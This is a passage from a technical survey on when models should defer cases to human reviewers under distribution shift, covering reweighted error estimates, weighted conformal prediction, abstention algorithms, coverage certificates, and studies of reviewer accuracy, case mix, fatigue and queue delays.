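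| Threshold | Source coverage | Source selective risk | Target coverage | Target selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100% | 7.2% | 100% | 12.0% |
| 0.85 | 89% | 4.2% | 85% | 7.6% |
| 0.95 | 58% | 1.9% | 50% | 3.0% |

If the clinic allows at most 5% errors on the cases the model keeps, the right threshold rises from 0.85 in the source to 0.95 in the target. People must now take half of the cases instead of 11%. A separate threshold for each age group would reduce their work. With 0.85 for younger patients and 0.95 for older ones, the model keeps 65% of the target cases at an error rate of 3.8%.

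If the source data include the doctor's answers, the same weights give an estimate of the doctor's average advantage over the model in the target. When the scores carry no information, whether to defer every case or none depends on this advantage. The estimate is valid only if the doctor is as accurate on each kind of photograph in the target as in the source.

### Effective sample size

Weighting makes the estimates less precise, because a few cases now stand for many. A common rule of thumb, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use to explain their results, gives the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative:

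effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In the example this is 1,000²/2,778 = 360, so the 1,000 source cases are equivalent to about 360 target cases. The choice of 0.95 as the threshold depends heavily on two source cases, the errors on older patients, which make up two thirds of the weighted errors. If the model's true error rate on these patients is 5%, the chance of four or more errors among 40 cases is about one in seven. Four errors would have raised the estimated selective risk from 3% to 5%.

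A single very large weight can make the estimate unreliable. Suppose that only one of 1,000 source photographs is of a kind that makes up 10% of the target. Its weight is 100, the others have weights of about 0.9, and the effective sample size is about 92. If the model is wrong on 30 of the other photographs, the estimated error rate for keeping everything is 2.7% if the model is right on the heavily weighted photograph and 12.7% if it is wrong.

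Developers often clip large weights to make the estimate steadier. If they cap the weight of 100 at 10, the two possible estimates become 3.0% and 4.1%. Both are below 5%, but the true rate could still be anywhere from 2.7% to 12.7%. Clipping in effect removes 9% of the target from the calculation, so a cautious estimate has to add that share back as possible errors. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) accounts for this bias and shows how to choose the cap before seeing any labels.

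### Estimating the weights

In practice developers rarely know w(x). One way to estimate it is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If p(x) is its estimated probability that x comes from the target, then

w(x) ≈ [ p(x) / (1 − p(x)) ] · (number of source inputs / number of target inputs)

With samples of equal size, a probability of 0.8 gives a weight of 4, and a probability of 1 gives an infinite weight. Infinite weights occurred in about 2% of cases when Tibshirani and colleagues used a flexible classifier, so they kept its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99.

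Estimated weights can work better than the true ones. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that estimating the ratio from a sample that includes the calibration inputs can reduce the variance of the result. The age example suggests why. If the source sample happens to contain 110 older patients instead of the expected 100, the true weights make them about 53% of the weighted sample, while weights based on the actual count make them exactly 50%, as in the target.

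### When reweighting fails

Reweighting requires p(y | x) to stay the same. If a new guideline changes the correct answers, no weighting of the inputs will fix the old labels. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats label shift with the same method, but with weights that depend on the label. If the share of patients with the disease rises from 20% to 40%, diseased eyes get a weight of 2 and healthy eyes 0.75. However, unlabelled photographs do not directly reveal the new share.

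Source and target must also overlap, meaning every kind of target input must occur in the source. Suppose 30% of the target photographs come from a camera that the source lacks. The weighted source cases can represent only the other 70%. If the estimated error rate is 3%, the true rate if the model keeps every photograph could be anywhere from 2.1% to 32.1%. A support gate solves this by sending all photographs from the new camera to people, so that the estimate applies to exactly the cases that remain.

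Finally, the weights have to be simple enough to estimate. Estimating a ratio for whole photographs is difficult, but developers can avoid it if they know what caused the shift. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of two hospitals whose patients differ only in the mix of a sensitive characteristic, such as sex. The second hospital needs to share only the proportion of its patients in each group, because each group's weight is the ratio of its proportions at the two hospitals. These weights are wrong if the patients within a group also differ between the hospitals.

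### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, described earlier for rejectors, includes every answer whose misfit is below a cutoff taken from calibration cases. Tibshirani and colleagues adapted it to covariate shift by letting each calibration case count in proportion to its weight. For a new input x, calibration case i has the share

share of case i = w(xᵢ) / (Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x))

For a 90% guarantee, the cutoff is the smallest misfit at which the shares of all cases with that misfit or less add up to at least 90%. The new case also has a share, and the method treats its misfit as infinitely large. If its share is above 10%, no finite cutoff can reach 90%, so the set contains every possible answer. With a total calibration weight of 1,000, this happens when w(x) exceeds about 111. A system that defers cases with several plausible answers would send this input to a person.

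One test of the method used 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. On a test set resampled to create a covariate shift, ordinary conformal intervals contained it 82.2% of the time. Weighting raised this to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. The results varied more across random splits of the data than without a shift. Ordinary conformal prediction varied by the same amount when it used only as many calibration cases as the effective sample size.

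The 90% is an average over all the calibration samples developers might have drawn, but a clinic has only one. Even without a shift, about half of large calibration samples give a cutoff that is slightly too low. Pournaderi derives a safety margin for a single sample and gives the example of a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the source and 1% of the target. The subgroup's weight is about 21, so a bound based on the largest weight would treat 1,200 calibration cases as if there were only 57. Pournaderi's bound depends mainly on the average weight in the 5% of the target with the highest weights. That average is 5.2, so the same cases count as about 230. The paper also shows that some loss is unavoidable for any method that sets a cutoff. The lower bound on this loss depends on the average squared weight, as the effective sample size does, and here corresponds to about 1,000 cases.

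The guarantee is also an average over inputs. As *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) notes, weighting restores the overall rate without ensuring a similar rate for each kind of input. For routing, this matters because, as with the conformal rejectors described earlier, all the errors can fall on sets with a single answer. If the model keeps only the cases with such sets, a share C of the total, and the sets miss the correct answer in at most a share α of all cases, then

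error rate on the kept cases ≤ α / C

With α = 10%, the limit is about 12% if the model keeps 85% of the cases and 50% if it keeps 20%. The guarantee is therefore weakest when a shift has made most sets large. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites a drug-discovery dataset in which the sets were meant to miss 1% of outcomes, but more than 30% of the sets containing only "active" were wrong. The paper's method recalibrates for the selected cases, using only calibration cases that would have led to the same selection.

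Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, distinguish two quantities that developers might want to limit. If the model keeps 100 of 1,000 cases and gets 20 wrong, the errors are 2% of all cases (the marginal risk) but 20% of the kept ones (the selective risk). Their method gives each case a number E ≥ 0, computed from calibration data, such that the average of L · E is at most 1, where L is the unknown loss from trusting the model. To limit the marginal risk to α, the system trusts the model when E ≥ 1/α. This works because the indicator 1{E ≥ 1/α} is never larger than α · E, so

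E[ L · 1{E ≥ 1/α} ] ≤ α · E[ L · E ] ≤ α

For the selective risk, the method compares the numbers for a whole batch of cases at once. Both versions can be extended to covariate shift with weights, but neither guarantees that the model will keep any cases.

### Abstaining where source and target do not overlap

Reweighting has nothing to offer for target inputs that the source lacks. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, replaced the overlap assumption with the option to abstain. In their framework, PQ learning, P is the source distribution and Q the target. From n labelled source cases and n unlabelled target inputs, a learner produces a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it will answer. If f gives the correct answers, the learner must ensure, with high probability, that

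P_source(x ∉ S) + P_target(x ∈ S and h(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε

The first term is the share of source cases on which the learner abstains. The second is the share of all target cases that it keeps and gets wrong. The second term is a marginal risk, so the error rate on the kept cases can again be much higher if the learner keeps few of them.

The definition limits abstention on the source because nobody can limit it on the target in advance. If all the target inputs are new, the learner should abstain on all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that

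abstention in the target ≤ abstention in the source + TV(P, Q)

The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. If 30% of target photographs come from a new camera and the rest are like the source, the distance is 0.3. A learner that abstains on 1% of source cases would then abstain on at most 31% of target cases.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains h on the source data. It then looks for another classifier of the same type that agrees with h on every source case but disagrees with it on inputs in S that make up more than a share ε of the target sample. It removes those inputs from S and repeats the search until it finds no such classifier. Each round removes more than a share ε of the target sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The batch test of Ginsberg and colleagues uses a similar search to raise an alarm,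 while Rejectron uses it to decide which cases to withhold.

Few errors remain when the algorithm stops. The correct rule f agrees with h on all the source cases, so if h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the target sample within S, the search could have found f and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm rarely abstains on new source cases because every classifier the search found agreed with h on all the old ones.

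The bounds are loose. With probability at least 1 − δ, the kept errors are at most 2ε* and the abstention on source cases at most ε*, where

ε* = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that classifiers of the chosen type can label in every possible way. With d = 10, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 cases of each kind, the limits are about 20% for kept errors and 10% for abstention. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some problems, no method can make the sum of these two rates shrink faster than √(d/n). Halving the sum therefore takes four times as much data, compared with roughly twice as much in ordinary learning without a shift.

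The main results assume that some classifier of the chosen type is right on every case. If the best one has an error rate of η on both source and target data, no method can guarantee that errors and abstentions together are below the order of √η, which is 10% when η is 1%. The experiments were small. In one, the simplest version of a related algorithm was trained on lower-case handwritten letters and tested on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. It achieved high accuracy and abstained mostly on capitals.

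### Abstaining at a fixed price

A clinic can usually put a number on the loss from sending a case to a doctor. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) assigns a fixed loss to each abstention and a loss of 1 to each error, as in Chow's original problem. If the reviewers in a deferral system are equally accurate on every kind of case, the fixed loss is the expected loss from deferring, which was 0.15 in the routine-and-rare example.

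Their method considers every classifier g of the chosen type that agrees with all the source labels, since any of these might be the correct rule. It then chooses a probability of abstaining, aᵢ, for each target input so as to minimise the largest possible loss:

minimise over a: max over g of (1/n) · Σ [ aᵢ · price + (1 − aᵢ) · 1{h(xᵢ) ≠ g(xᵢ)} ]

Everything in this expression is known, including the target inputs. Kalai and Kanade prove that the expected loss is at most

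price · TV(P, Q) + 2d · log₂(3n) / n

With d = 10 and n = 100,000, the second term is about 0.004. If 30% of photographs come from a new camera, the bound at a price of 0.15 is 0.045 + 0.004 = 0.049. This is close to the loss from sending every photograph from the new camera to a doctor, although the method has no information about which photographs those are. If there is no shift, the first term disappears, and protection against a shift adds only about 0.004 to the bound. PQ learning can't achieve this because it must limit source abstention separately.

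A further version of the bound avoids paying for a mere change in frequencies. For any k ≥ 1, let D_k be the total amount by which target frequencies exceed k times the source frequencies. The expected loss is also at most

price · D_k + k · 2d · log₂(3n) / n

When rare cases rise from 10% to 50% of the mix, the total variation distance is 0.4 and the first bound is 0.064. No case is more than five times as common as before, so D₅ is 0 and the second bound is 5 × 0.0036 = 0.018. If the source has enough examples of a rare type of case, the model need not hand those cases to a human just because they have become common.

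Both algorithms rely on a subroutine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any set of labelled examples, even contradictory ones. Kalai and Kanade note that finding this classifier is NP-hard for many simple types of classifier. Developers can substitute ordinary neural-network training, but they lose the guarantee.

The difficulty is not specific to these two algorithms. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) explains that PQ learning for every source distribution is as hard as a learning problem that researchers believe takes time exponential in the square root of the number of features, even for classifiers with a straight boundary. The paper gives faster algorithms for source inputs that follow a bell-shaped distribution or consist of independent coin flips. For straight boundaries with noisy labels, the running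 time is the number of features raised to a power that grows roughly as 1/ε⁴. At ε = 0.1, 1/ε⁴ is 10,000, so the result is of theoretical interest only.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to sequences of decisions, such as driving. The system learns from an expert's actions in one environment and from the situations the same expert met in another, without the actions taken there. It continues only while its policy chooses the same action as a small set of alternative policies, all of which are consistent with the expert's recorded actions. If the total loss over a sequence is bounded, the number of examples the system needs does not grow directly with the sequence's length.

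### Promising both accuracy and coverage

None of these guarantees helps an operator who has staff for only 40% of cases and needs the model to answer the rest. *Certify or Refuse* studies the setting where the model must answer at least a share β of target cases and get at most a share α of those answers wrong. The method takes n labelled source cases, m unlabelled target inputs and a list of thresholds fixed in advance. It either certifies that one threshold meets both requirements, with 95% confidence in the experiments, or refuses.

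Some requirements cannot be met with any amount of data. In the age example, suppose the limit is α = 5% and the model keeps target cases in order of their chance of error, lowest first. The three groups with the lowest error rates contain 650 of every 1,000 cases and 25 errors, which is 7.5 fewer than the limit allows. The next group has an error rate of 20%, so each case from it reduces that margin by 0.15, and the model can keep 50 more. The highest possible coverage, β*, is therefore 70%. An operator who wants 80% coverage has to accept a higher error rate or find a better model.

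Below that limit, the two kinds of data pay for different things. Unlabelled target inputs show what share the model keeps, which is a simple count. Labelled source cases, suitably weighted, show how many of the kept answers are wrong. Let s = β* − β be the slack and κ the amount by which the error rate of the last cases added exceeds α. Leaving out constants and logarithms, certification takes about

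n ≈ β / (κs)² labelled source cases and m ≈ β / s² unlabelled target inputs

If the operator in the example asks for 65% coverage, s is 0.05 and κ is 0.15, so the operator needs about 11,600 labelled cases and 260 unlabelled ones. The labelled sample must be larger because it is used to detect a reserve of only κs = 0.75% of cases. Halving the slack quadruples both numbers. In simulations, the required number of labelled cases rose at almost exactly this rate as the slack shrank.

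These figures assume that the developers know the weights. If they know only that no weight exceeds some limit B, no valid method can issue a certificate in every case that would justify one, however much data it has. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of source photographs, with no visible pattern, and the operator allows 15% errors at full coverage. In one possible target, the mix of photographs is the same as in the source. In another, the photographs that the model gets wrong are twice as common, so its error rate is 20%. No weight exceeds 2, and each photograph's correct answer stays the same. If no photograph appears twice, unlabelled samples from the two targets look alike, so a method that issues a certificate for the first target will also issue a false one for the second.

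To rule out such cases, the practical version of the method assumes that the weights are constant within each of K groups chosen in advance, such as the two age groups. This version produced false certificates when the weights were deliberately made to correlate with the model's errors within groups.

The main test covered 1,024 simulated settings, most with 1,000 runs each. The experiments also included three simpler methods that do not guarantee both requirements.

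| Method | Settings with certificates | False certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate with known weights | 583 | 0 |
| Certificate with estimated weights | 8 | 0 |
| Limit on errors without a coverage requirement | 112 | 107,157 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 60,469 |
| Estimates treated as exact | 1,024 | 190,914 |

The certificates were reliable, but the version that a clinic could use, which estimates the weights, almost never issued one. In one setting, the version with known weights began to issue certificates at 4,096 cases and always did so at 16,384. The version with estimated weights needed 524,288 and 1,048,576 cases, or 128 and 64 times as many. The two versions also differ in some other details, so these ratios are an upper estimate of how much not knowing the weights increases the number of cases needed. Using more groups made certification harder still.

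| Number of groups | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a certificate, about 1 million cases | 100% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs with a certificate, about 4 million cases | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The simulations also suggest calculating the effective sample size only for the cases the model would keep. In one family of 640 simulated settings, a measure based on the kept cases had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the amount of data each setting needed, compared with 0.03 for the overall effective sample size. In a second family, the correlation for the measure based on kept cases was weaker, at 0.50. In the age example, the 580 source cases with a confidence of 0.95 have an effective sample size of about 214.

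The test on real data used language models that answer questions about a given text. The source was SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia articles, and the target was NewsQA, which has questions about news stories. The operator wanted the model to answer at least 60% of questions with at most 10% errors. The method refused in all 1,000 runs with each of two models, Llama-3-8B and the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

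Labels for 4,212 target questions later showed that the refusals were correct. With 10% errors allowed, Llama could have answered about 5% of the questions and DeepSeek about 21%. Even with 20% allowed, DeepSeek could have answered only 52.5%. The method that treats estimates as exact approved Llama in 99.9% of runs, and 27.8% of the answers it let through were wrong. The refusals are weaker evidence for the certificate, because the certificate method approved only 8 of 1,024 simulated settings and might also have refused a requirement that could be met.

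After a refusal, the method reports which requirement it could not verify. More unlabelled inputs may help if the problem is the share of cases kept, and more labelled cases may help if it is the error rate. Here the problem was the error rate, but no amount of data would have been enough. To keep errors within 10%, an operator using DeepSeek would have to send about 79% of the questions to people instead of the planned 40%, and the certificate would not cover any mistakes those people made.

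## How people perform on the cases sent to them

Most of the tests described so far used simulated reviewers, whose accuracy the experimenters fixed in advance. Real people, like models, may do worse on unfamiliar inputs. Their accuracy can also depend on the routing rule, because the rule determines which cases they see, in what mix, and how many in a day.

### People and models on unfamiliar inputs

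Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, compared people with models on cases from outside the models' source data. Two of the three tasks used records of American defendants. In one, participants predicted whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release, and in the other whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third task, participants read an online biography and chose the person's profession from five options, such as surgeon or teacher.

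For each task, the experimenters trained a simple linear classifier on only part of the data. The defendants in the training data were at least 25 years old in the first task and 26 in the second, and the biographies had at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies were the unfamiliar cases. Each task had 1,296 participants, recruited online and divided into six groups of 216. Each participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. One group had no help from the model, which is the closest match to routing. The table compares this group with the model on the same cases.

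| Task | Cases | People alone | Model alone | People minus model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | familiar | 60.9% | 68.4% | −7.5 |
| Pretrial release | unfamiliar | 55.9% | 55.0% | +0.9 |
| Reoffending | familiar | 60.0% | 65.5% | −5.5 |
| Reoffending | unfamiliar | 54.5% | 56.1% | −1.6 |
| Professions | familiar | 63.5% | 84.1% | −20.6 |
| Professions | unfamiliar | 68.4% | 76.6% | −8.2 |

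People handled the shift better than the model in every task. On younger defendants, their accuracy fell by about 5 points in both tasks, while the model's fell by 13 and 9 points. They were more accurate on short biographies than on long ones. These results are less surprising because young defendants and short biographies were new to the model but not to people. A doctor who has never seen images from a new camera would not have that advantage.

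People's performance held up better than the model's, but if each row is treated as one kind of case, the model should still keep five of the six, even with no penalty for deferring. The exception is pretrial release for younger defendants, where people did better by 0.9 points. That estimate is based on 2,160 human answers, so its standard error is at least 1 point, and any realistic penalty for deferring would be larger than the 0.9-point difference.

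The design probably made people look good relative to the model on the unfamiliar cases. The experimenters chose the age and length cutoffs to produce a large drop in the model's accuracy, then picked the sample with the largest drop from five random samples of test cases. On the other hand, the participants were not judges or recruiters, and some may have answered carelessly. The experimenters also balanced the test cases so that half of the defendants had each outcome. Guessing would have been right half the time, and neither people nor the model did much better on the younger defendants.

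### Advice is a different task from deferral

The other five groups learned from examples that showed the model's predictions and explanations. Three of these groups also saw its predictions while they judged the test cases. Every group was less accurate than the model on familiar cases in all three tasks, and on unfamiliar biographies. On the younger defendants, some groups scored slightly higher than the model, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The gap between people and the model was smaller on unfamiliar cases in nearly every comparison.

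Results from people who see the model's answer don't show how well routing would work, though researchers often cite them as evidence about how people and models work together. People who see the answer can copy the model's mistakes or reject its correct answers. A person who receives a deferred case decides without that answer, so the relevant figure is the accuracy of people alone. The effect of advice also varies by task. In the two tasks with defendants, participants agreed with the model less often on unfamiliar cases, which was appropriate because the model was less accurate on them. In the professions task, they agreed with it more often on unfamiliar biographies, although it made more mistakes there.

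A model can also do better than people on difficult cases. Microsoft AI (October 2026) reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* that, on very hard simulated cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, an AI system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. A router that sent physicians the cases on which the system was least confident could make the results worse, because the physicians might do even worse than the system on those cases.

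### How people and models differ from topic to topic

A learned rejector relies on the assumption that the pattern it found in the source, such as "the human is better on this kind of case", also holds in the target. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, tested a similar assumption by leaving out whole topics. They used two collections of forecasts made by both people and language models, one on 181 questions about future events and the other on the results of 43 social science experiments.

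For each topic, they fitted a formula on all the other topics:

forecast = β₀ + β₁ · (human forecast) + β₂ · (model forecast)

The weights β₁ and β₂ reflect how much each forecaster's prediction should count. The formula was then applied to the held-out topic, and its mean squared error was compared with that of a formula fitted on other cases from the same topic. The table gives results for six of the ten social science topics, with errors in thousandths. The last column shows how much the slope relating human forecasts to model forecasts differed between the held-out topic and the others.

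| Held-out topic | Error, formula from other topics | Error, formula from the same topic | Difference in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration attitudes | 2.94 | 0.47 | +0.34 |
| Race and ethnicity | 2.62 | 0.39 | +0.40 |
| Credibility in sexual misconduct cases | 20.46 | 13.28 | +0.28 |
| Framing | 12.26 | 12.01 | +0.18 |
| Gender norms | 14.03 | 14.40 | +0.43 |
| Representation | 0.06 | 0.20 | +0.77 |

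On immigration and on race, the formula fitted to other topics had more than six times the error of one fitted to the topic itself. On gender norms and representation, it did slightly better than the topic's own formula, perhaps because it was fitted to more data. On questions about future events, it did worse than the topic's own formula on two of the four topics and better on the other two.

Developers can compute the slope from unlabelled cases, since it only compares the human's answers with the model's. But a change in the slope is not a reliable sign that the old weights no longer apply. The slope differed most on representation, where the imported formula worked well.

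The study combined forecasts instead of assigning each case to a human or a model, and its 43 experiments covered ten topics, so there were only a few per topic. It is still relevant to routing, because the forecast weights and a learned rejector both depend on who is more reliable on which cases. On a new topic, developers need some cases with the correct answer, the human's answer and the model's answer. Comparing the human's answers with the model's is not a substitute for having the correct ones.

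Byun and Wilder also found that people and models tended to make similar errors, with a correlation of 0.96 on the questions about future events and 0.22 on the social science experiments. When errors are highly correlated, a router that identifies the model's worst cases may still gain little by deferring them to people. The 0.96 figure probably overstates the problem. If an event had a 30% chance and both forecasters said so, their errors would be identical whatever happened, even though neither had made a mistake. For decisions with a clear right answer, a better measure is how often the human is right on the cases the model gets wrong.

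### How the mix of deferred cases affects people

A routing rule can change a person's accuracy by changing the mix of images they see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) first showed that common rules send people a skewed selection. They tested a confidence threshold, a rule that compares the classifier's confidence with a prediction of human error, and the learned method of Mozannar and colleagues. In a collection of chest X-rays, 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the rules sent 10% of all test images to people, they sent between 38% and 48% of those showing a collapsed lung.

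The skew grows when a class is rarer in the source than in the target. In a second test, the classifiers sorted pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. The experimenters removed most examples of one class from the training data and left the test data unchanged. That class's share of the deferred pictures rose from about half to about 90% with two of the rules, and from 46% to 67% with the rule that predicts human error.

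They then tested how such a selection affects people. In the final sample, 226 online participants each classified 150 galaxy pictures that the learned rule had deferred. The share of pictures showing smooth galaxies was 50% for one group, 90% for another, and 10% for the third. All three groups saw pictures from the same two pools, so picture difficulty could not explain a difference between groups. Participants received no feedback on their answers.

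| Pictures shown | Right on smooth | Right on non-smooth | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half smooth | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the overall accuracy and the other class's accuracy.)

In both skewed groups, people did worse on whichever class was common. The study's statistical test found no overall effect of the mix (p = 0.735), even though accuracy fell from 75% to 65%, probably because the test gives both classes equal weight. The average of the two class accuracies was nearly constant across the three groups, at 75%, 74% and 72%. The skew moved errors from the rare class to the common one, which made up nine tenths of the pictures, so people got more pictures wrong overall.

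The participants seem to have expected a balanced mix. Those shown smooth pictures 90% of the time answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time, and those shown non-smooth pictures 90% of the time answered "non-smooth" about 60% of the time. Pesenti and colleagues compare this to students who doubt a correct answer on a multiple-choice test because the same letter has come up several times in a row. In an exploratory analysis, the longer participants in the skewed groups had repeated one answer, the less likely they were to be right when they switched to the other.

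That last finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because a participant who judged each picture separately would produce a similar pattern. When 90% of the pictures are smooth, long runs are mostly runs of "smooth" answers, so the switch that ends them is usually to "non-smooth", which is usually wrong. At the accuracies in the table, such a participant would be right on about 64% of switches after a single answer and 43% after a run of five. The study's analysis adjusted for differences between pictures and participants, which may remove part of this effect but perhaps not all.

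Studies of airport screening and mammography have found the opposite problem, that people tend to miss rare targets. The difference may come from training, feedback or the nature of the task, and nobody has yet settled which effect would be stronger in, for example, doctors who read deferred eye photographs. Either way, a doctor's accuracy on the cases a router selects may differ from their accuracy on a random sample of patients. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers what mix of cases to expect, which is an easy remedy to try first.

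### Counting cases to predict fatigue

People who receive more cases may also tire. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a router that takes this into account. It assumes that a reviewer's accuracy depends on n, the number of cases the reviewer has handled in the session. Accuracy first rises from a starting level a₀ to a peak:

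accuracy = a₀ + (a_peak − a₀) · (n / n_peak)²

After n_peak cases it falls along an S-shaped curve towards a base level:

accuracy = a_base + (a_peak − a_base) / (1 + exp(k · (n − n_mid)))

Here n_mid is the point of steepest decline and k sets how sudden it is. In one of the paper's example settings, a reviewer's accuracy over a session of 200 cases starts at 80%, peaks at 95% on the fifth case, and falls to 89% by the 80th case, 56% by the 120th and 50% by the 160th.

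With this reviewer, a clinic that defers 40% of 200 cases gets 80 answers, of which about 93% are right. If it defers 80%, it gets 160 answers, of which 78% are right, but only about 62% of the additional 80 are right. The clinic should therefore leave those additional cases to a model that gets 70% of them right, even though the reviewer's average over all 160 is higher.

The router receives the current image and the number of cases deferred so far. It learns by trial and error in simulated sessions, with a reward for each right answer and a penalty that grows when it defers more or fewer cases than the chosen range allows. Each session has a reviewer with a different, randomly chosen fatigue curve, so the router learns a policy for reviewers in general. In effect, it lowers its estimate of the reviewer's accuracy as the case count rises, and never checks whether the reviewer has started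 to make mistakes.

The table shows how it performed on small photographs in 100 categories, with types of reviewer that the experimenters had not specifically tuned it for. The score is the whole system's accuracy, averaged over all deferral rates.

| Simulated reviewer | Fatigue-aware router | Best of four other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 79.7 | 77.3 |
| Normal fatigue | 76.2 | 71.6 |
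| Rapid fatigue | 71.7 | 67.5 |

In the main tests on four image collections, the router's lead over the next best method ranged from 0.9 to 3.0 points. Another test replaced the invented curve with a decline recorded among radiologists, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. The router again did best, although this test used images of colon tissue and the individual answers were still simulated.

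These simulations leave out much of what makes fatigue hard to predict. They assume that every case tires the reviewer equally, that the reviewer does not recover until the next session, and that mistakes are equally likely on easy and hard images. If unfamiliar cases take more effort, as seems likely, a reviewer could tire much sooner after a covariate shift than one would expect from the number of cases.

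### Learning from the reviewer's recent answers

The expert-drift method of Mou and colleagues, described earlier, instead tracks the individual reviewer's record on deferred cases. It uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next. For each case, the network receives the image and whether the reviewer's last checked answer was right. The simpler version has a separate deferral score for each position in the session and carries no information between cases.

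In the first test, the simulated reviewers followed the accuracy curves of three real people who had labelled images of animals and vehicles. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system over sessions of 50 images.

| Router | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning to defer | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Separate score for each position | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
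| Recurrent network, with feedback | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent network, no feedback | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

Both versions clearly beat the ordinary router, but feedback on the reviewer's answers contributed little. Without it, the recurrent network lost at most 0.36 points. Most of the gain came from information about when in the session the reviewer usually gets worse. When the experimenters temporarily lowered a reviewer's accuracy by 15 points, a change absent from the training data, feedback added up to 0.58 points, which helped but was small compared with the drop.

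The experimenters also replayed 200 real answers from each of the three people. The recurrent network gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points over the ordinary router, close to the simulated gains, although 200 answers were too few to confirm the 0.8-point gain. Real answers are better evidence than simulated ones because real people make more mistakes on some images than on others.

The medical test relied more on simulation. Mou and colleagues took the pattern of a radiologist's working week from a study of fatigue, rescaled it, and exaggerated the changes to make differences between methods visible. Averaged over 14 findings on chest X-rays, the system's AUROC rose from 0.792 to about 0.837 for general patients and from 0.774 to about 0.807 for emergency patients. The gains would probably be smaller with a normal amount of drift.

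Neither this method nor the fatigue-aware one has been tested under a shift in the inputs. Both learn a pattern of human accuracy from the source data, and a new camera or patient group could change that pattern. Feedback should then matter more, but it requires someone to determine the correct answer soon after the reviewer decides. A content moderation team might do this with a second reading, but a clinic that waits months for confirmed diagnoses would have to rely on the old pattern. Mou and colleagues also suggest deferring an occasional case solely to check the reviewer's accuracy, so that the system can detect when it recovers.

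### A queue when the deferral rate doubles

Even a reviewer who never tires can become a bottleneck. Suppose that 45 photographs reach a clinic every hour and that its one doctor reads 10 an hour on average. In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals and random reading times, the average time from deferral to diagnosis is

average time = 1 / (reading capacity − deferred cases per hour)

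| Deferral rate | Deferred per hour | Doctor busy | Average time to diagnosis | Photographs waiting or being read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 45% of the time | 11 minutes | 0.8 |
| 20% | 9 | 90% of the time | 60 minutes | 9 |
| 25% | 11.25 | always | no stable average | grows by 1.25 an hour |

Doubling the deferral rate from 10% to 20% makes the average time a photograph spends waiting or being read more than five times as long. The effect of one more deferral on the total time for all photographs grows even faster, because it also delays the photographs behind it. One more deferral adds about 20 minutes to that total at a rate of 10%, and about 10 hours at 20%.

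The charge for deferring should include this delay. Suppose a wrong diagnosis counts as a loss of 1, the doctor's time as 0.05 per photograph, and each hour of delay as 0.005. The charge for one more deferral is then 0.052 when the clinic defers 10% of photographs and 0.10 when it defers 20%. If the doctor is 7 percentage points more accurate than the model on some kind of photograph, the clinic should defer it when the doctor is mostly free but leave it to the model when the doctor is busy 90% of the time.

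The queue-aware rule of Saketos and colleagues defers a case when the model's accuracy at its confidence level for that case is below a threshold that depends on the queue. With an error penalty of 1, the threshold is 95% if the penalty for one more deferral is 0.05, and 70% if a long queue has raised that penalty to 0.30. When the queue is full, the model has to handle every case.

The router starts without information about how accurate the model is at each confidence level, as a clinic would after a shift. It learns only from cases that experts have finished reviewing. After a few lucky answers, an ordinary learner could overestimate the model's accuracy at some level, stop deferring those cases, and never get the data to correct its mistake. To prevent this, the router uses a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises as evidence accumulates. It therefore defers more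 cases at first, unless the queue is too long.

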